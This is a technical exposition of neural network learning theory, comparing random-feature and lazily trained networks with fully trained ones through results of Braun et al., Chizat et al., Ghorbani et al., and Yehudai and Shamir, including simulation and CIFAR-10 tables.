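Braun, Kohler and colleagues (2021), in *The Smoking Gun*, proved a convergence rate for a network whose weights all come from gradient descent. It has about √n logistic units and a constant. They draw the inner weights evenly from a sphere of radius B and the biases evenly between −B√d and B√d, and start the outer weights at or near zero. Gradient descent then changes all of them to reduce

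(1/n) Σ_i [y_i − f(x_i)]² + (a/K) Σ_j c_j²,

where a is any positive constant. The theorem requires the target's Fourier transform F to satisfy

|F(ω)| ≤ C/(|ω|^(d+1) (log |ω|)²) for |ω| ≥ 2,

which is slightly stronger than Barron's condition. Integrable derivatives up to order d + 2 are enough for it. After the usual truncation, the expected squared error is at most of order (log n)^4/√n, and one random start is enough.

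The proof uses the initial units as a basis, and its first step is to find a good network among them. Barron's sampling argument draws step units from a distribution that depends on the target. Braun and colleagues instead draw units from a distribution that doesn't depend on the target, and keep each one with a probability that is higher where Barron's distribution is denser. The units they keep are an exact sample from Barron's distribution. The network that uses only these units has a squared error of order (log n)^4/K.

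The next step shows that the inner weights of these units barely change during training. B is so large that, with high probability, the argument of every useful unit is at least (log n)² away from zero at every observation. The slope of the logistic function there is at most e^(−(log n)²), which is below 10^(−82) for a million observations. Every gradient descent update to an inner weight includes this slope as a factor, so the updates are negligible. The remaining problem is a ridge regression in the outer weights, which gradient descent solves at a geometric rate.

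Gradient descent is unnecessary here because Braun and colleagues also prove the same rate for least squares on the same random units, which takes a single linear computation. They describe the method as "representation guessing". For a million observations and ten inputs, the theorem's formulas with all constants set to 1 give B ≈ 6 × 10^16 and about 4 × 10^19 gradient steps. The factor (log n)^4 also matters, since (log n)^4/√n falls below 1 only beyond about 200 billion observations.

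The rate is consistent with Barron's lower bound for functions fixed in advance, because the hard targets in that bound are single high-frequency cosines, which the condition above excludes by limiting each frequency separately. Every target that meets the condition has Sobolev smoothness d/2 + 1, so a linear sieve of polynomials or splines reaches Stone's rate for that smoothness, n^(−1/2−1/(2(d+1))), slightly faster than n^(−1/2). Selecting units is therefore unnecessary for the targets the theorem covers.

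A single steep unit also meets the condition, after a smooth cut-off outside the data, but only with a very large constant C. If its steepness is R, a random unit is useful only if its direction is within an angle of about 1/R of the steep unit's. With d inputs, the probability of drawing such a unit is of order R^(−(d−1)), so with ten inputs and R = 5 it takes about two million draws to get one.

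One of the six simulated targets was a single, gently sloping unit, tanh(0.2x₁ + 0.9x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 0.2x₅ + 0.6x₆), with inputs between 0 and 1. The table gives the median squared error over 50 samples, as a fraction of the error from predicting the average.

| Noise | Observations | Least squares on random units | Trained logistic network, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200 | 0.019 | 0.125 |
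| 5% | 400 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.047 | 0.124 |
| 20% | 400 | 0.023 | 0.010 |

Random units have lower error with 200 observations, but trained units have lower error with 400. Over all six targets, least squares on random units had the lowest error in 15 of 24 settings. The comparison favours this method, however, because Braun and colleagues tuned the steepness of the random units and kept the best of ten draws, but tuned only the number of units for the trained networks.

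### The first-order expansion around the starting weights

Inner weights can also stay near their starting values in networks whose units are not steep. In a wide network, a tiny change in every unit can add up to a large change in the output. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) uses the term lazy training for networks that stay close to their first-order expansion around the starting weights throughout training.

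For one hidden layer, let c_j, w_j and b_j be the starting values, Δc_j, Δw_j and Δb_j their changes during training, and u_j = w_j·x + b_j. The expansion is

f(x) ≈ f_start(x) + Σ_j Δc_j σ(u_j) + Σ_j c_j (Δw_j·x + Δb_j) σ′(u_j).

The right-hand side is linear in the weight changes. For each j, its basis contains the unit σ(u_j), its slope σ′(u_j), and the d products x₁σ′(u_j), …, x_dσ′(u_j), which gives K(d + 2) functions, one for each weight in the network. Training then amounts to regressing y − f_start on these functions. Mhaskar's construction uses finite differences to approximate derivatives such as σ′(u_j) and x₁σ′(u_j).

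The step sizes determine how much each group of functions contributes. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) analyses a ridge-regression version, in which smaller steps for the inner weights correspond to a larger penalty on their changes. As these steps shrink to zero, the functions with σ′ drop out, leaving the fixed-basis network.

Let the network be α Σ_{j=1}^K c_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), where α is a fixed scale and the starting weights are random numbers of order 1. If training has to change the output by about 1, and every weight moves by δ with effects that add up, the first-order change is about αKδ, so δ is about 1/(αK). The second-order terms, which the expansion leaves out, add up to about αKδ², which is also about 1/(αK), so the expansion is accurate when αK is large.

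With K = 10,000 units and α = 1/√K, each weight moves by about 0.01, and the expansion has an error of about 1%. With α = 1/K, each weight moves by about 1, and the omitted terms are as large as those kept. For random starting weights with mean zero, Chizat and colleagues derive a bound of the same form, K^(−1/2) + 1/(αK).

Lazy training does not require a wide network. Chizat and colleagues prove that multiplying the output by a large enough α makes almost any smooth model lazy, provided its output starts at zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights move by at most order 1/α and the output stays within order 1/α of the linear model's output. The proof covers continuous-time training, which gradient descent approximates only if its steps are small. For squared error, the bound on the gap between the model's output and the linear model's output grows with the square of the number of steps.

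A second theorem covers training until the network fits every observation. It requires α to grow like the inverse cube of the smallest singular value of the matrix of basis-function values. With smooth units, the singular values of this matrix can fall exponentially, so the required α can be very large.

Guarantees of this kind often require impractically large widths. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2019) proves that gradient descent on a wide classification network does nearly as well as the best polynomial of a given degree with bounded coefficients. With ten inputs, degree 1 and all other constants set to 1, the theorem requires more than 10^26 units.

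### Learning a single unit

The simplest test of the linear view is a target that is itself one unit, σ(w*·x), where w* has length 1. Suppose that σ is strictly increasing and that we fit a single unit σ(w·x) by gradient descent. The gradient of the mean squared error with respect to w is 2E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) σ′(w·x) x], where E is the average over the inputs. Its inner product with w − w* is

2E[(σ(w·x) − σ(w*·x)) (w·x − w*·x) σ′(w·x)].

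The two differences always have the same sign, and σ′ is positive, so this number is positive unless w = w*. Every small enough step therefore brings w closer to w*, and gradient descent cannot get stuck anywhere else.

Misiakiewicz and Montanari report a version for finite samples with noise. It covers bounded activations with a positive slope and bounded derivatives up to order three, such as the logistic function and tanh, and assumes inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions. Once the number of samples exceeds a constant times d log d, the squared error has only one local minimum, and gradient descent reaches it from any starting point.

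Random units do much worse on the same target. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) studies K units with random inner weight vectors of length 1 and no biases. It proves that if K lies well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), even the best outer weights, chosen with unlimited data, fit only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ.

For a tanh unit with many inputs, w*·x is approximately standard normal. A linear function then explains 93% of the target's variance, the cubic part another 5.6%, and higher powers the remaining 1.4%. Even powers contribute nothing, because tanh is odd. The table gives the share of variance that the random units leave unexplained. It includes a step from −1 to 1 as the limit of a very steep unit.

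| Target | K far below d³ | K far below d⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| tanh(w*·x) | at least 7% | at least 1.4% |
| Step in the direction w* | at least 36% | at least 26% |

With 100 inputs, d³ is a million and d⁵ is ten billion.

Counting dimensions explains the thresholds. On the sphere with 100 inputs, the purely cubic functions form a space of dimension 171,600. The cubic parts of 1,000 random units span at most 1,000 of these dimensions, and the random directions are independent of w*, so the units capture only about 0.6% of the target's cubic part. The same argument works for linear targets. Yehudai and Shamir prove that with at most d/2 random directions, any combination of the functions w_j·x misses at least a quarter of the variance of w*·x, with probability close to 1.

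Adding the slopes σ′ to the basis raises the degree by one, so the thresholds in the table become d² and d⁴ units. But each unit has about d coefficients instead of one, and with the same number of coefficients, the two bases miss the same share. The basis with slopes takes less computation to evaluate because about d coefficients share one unit.

Infinitely many units do not help if the data are limited. As the number of units goes to infinity, ridge regression on either basis becomes kernel ridge regression, and Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the same thresholds hold with n in place of K. With 100 inputs and far fewer than a million observations, kernel ridge regression misses at least 7% of the tanh unit's variance. The single trained unit needs on the order of d log d observations.

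These thresholds describe the limit of large d, but the effect also appeared at moderate sizes. In simulations with 20 to 100 inputs, random units fitted a simple quadratic function no better than a constant did. With 30 and 50 inputs, the basis of slopes also did no better than a constant on a sum of cubic functions of single inputs. When Ghorbani and colleagues aligned the inner weights with the coordinate axes and fitted only the outer weights, the error fell well below that of a constant. The failure therefore comes from choosing directions without regard to the target. The results also assume that inputs spread evenly over all directions, and Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that random units may do better if the data lie near a low-dimensional subspace.

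Barron's lower bound for fixed basis functions concerns the worst target, while Yehudai and Shamir's holds for every fixed direction w*. Their inputs are standard normal, and their target is a ReLU unit with |w*| = d³ and a bias of size at most 6d⁴ + 1. The K basis functions can be almost anything, including deep networks with random weights. A squared error of 1/50 requires the product of K and the largest outer weight to be exponentially large in d.

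The proof builds a triangle wave from about 6d² parallel ReLU units. Any fixed function has an exponentially small correlation with such a wave in a random direction. A combination of K basis functions with moderate outer weights therefore cannot match the wave, so it must also fail to match at least one of the wave's ReLU units.

The theorem concerns only extremely accurate fits. If the target is divided by d³ so that |w*| = 1, the squared error in the theorem becomes 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10^(−14) for 100 inputs. The theorem does not rule out a cruder fit with a moderate number of units, whereas the thresholds of Ghorbani and colleagues do. The comparison with gradient descent is incomplete because the positive results that Yehudai and Shamir cite for trained ReLU units mostly leave out the bias, though they expect this to make no real difference.

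### When the inner weights move

A very wide network behaves like its linear expansion when the scale α is 1/√K, but not when α is 1/K. Misiakiewicz and Montanari point out the paradox that arises if this difference is ignored. One trained unit learns the target from about d log d observations, but the linear expansion cannot learn it from any number of observations that grows like a fixed power of d, so adding units seems to make the network worse.

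The effect of the scale appears in the first steps of training. In a tanh network without biases whose output starts near zero and whose inner weights start small, σ′(u_j) is close to 1, so gradient descent moves w_j in the direction of c_j times the average of y_i x_i over the observations. For the tanh target, the expected value of this average is 0.61w*. With 100 inputs of variance 1 and 10,000 noiseless observations, its random error has a length of about 0.06. The gradient therefore reveals the direction w* almost immediately when n is much larger than d.

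At the scale 1/K, each unit moves far enough to line up with w* or −w*, so the network can then fit a function of the single variable w*·x. At the scale 1/√K, the gradient has the same direction, but each unit moves only by about 1/√K. These small shifts add up to a nearly linear function of w*·x, while the units still point in random directions. This agrees with the thresholds above, where the lazy network learns the linear part first.

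The later stages are harder to analyse. In the limit of many units at the scale 1/K, the units behave like a cloud of particles, each moving under a force that depends on the whole cloud. If the starting directions are random, the symmetry of the inputs means that only three numbers matter for each unit: its outer weight, the component of w_j along w*, and the length of the rest of w_j. The cloud therefore evolves in three dimensions, whatever the input dimension. Misiakiewicz and Montanari do not give a full proof that the cloud converges to the target.

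Experiments by Chizat and colleagues agree with the calculation, though they used ReLU units. They trained a network of 50 units on 1,000 observations of a target network with three ReLU units and 100 inputs. The test error rose with the size of the random starting weights until it levelled off at the error of the linear expansion. In another experiment, they increased the number of units, and the test error became high at the scale 1/√K but stayed near zero at 1/K. Large starting weights still led to a worse fit when they drew new observations at every step, so too little data was not the only cause. Better weights existed, but they were far from the starting weights.

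They found a similar gap in deep networks that classify the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| Method | Test images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 network, ordinary training | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 network, lazy training | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy training | 56.7% |
| Linear method with random features | 84.2% |

The last row, which Chizat and colleagues took from other work, suggests that linearity does not explain the whole gap. The lazy networks classified only 61% and 55% of their own training images correctly, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to ill-conditioning. A better-conditioned linear expansion might close part of the gap. In another study, a linearised network designed to avoid ill-conditioning reached 77.4%.
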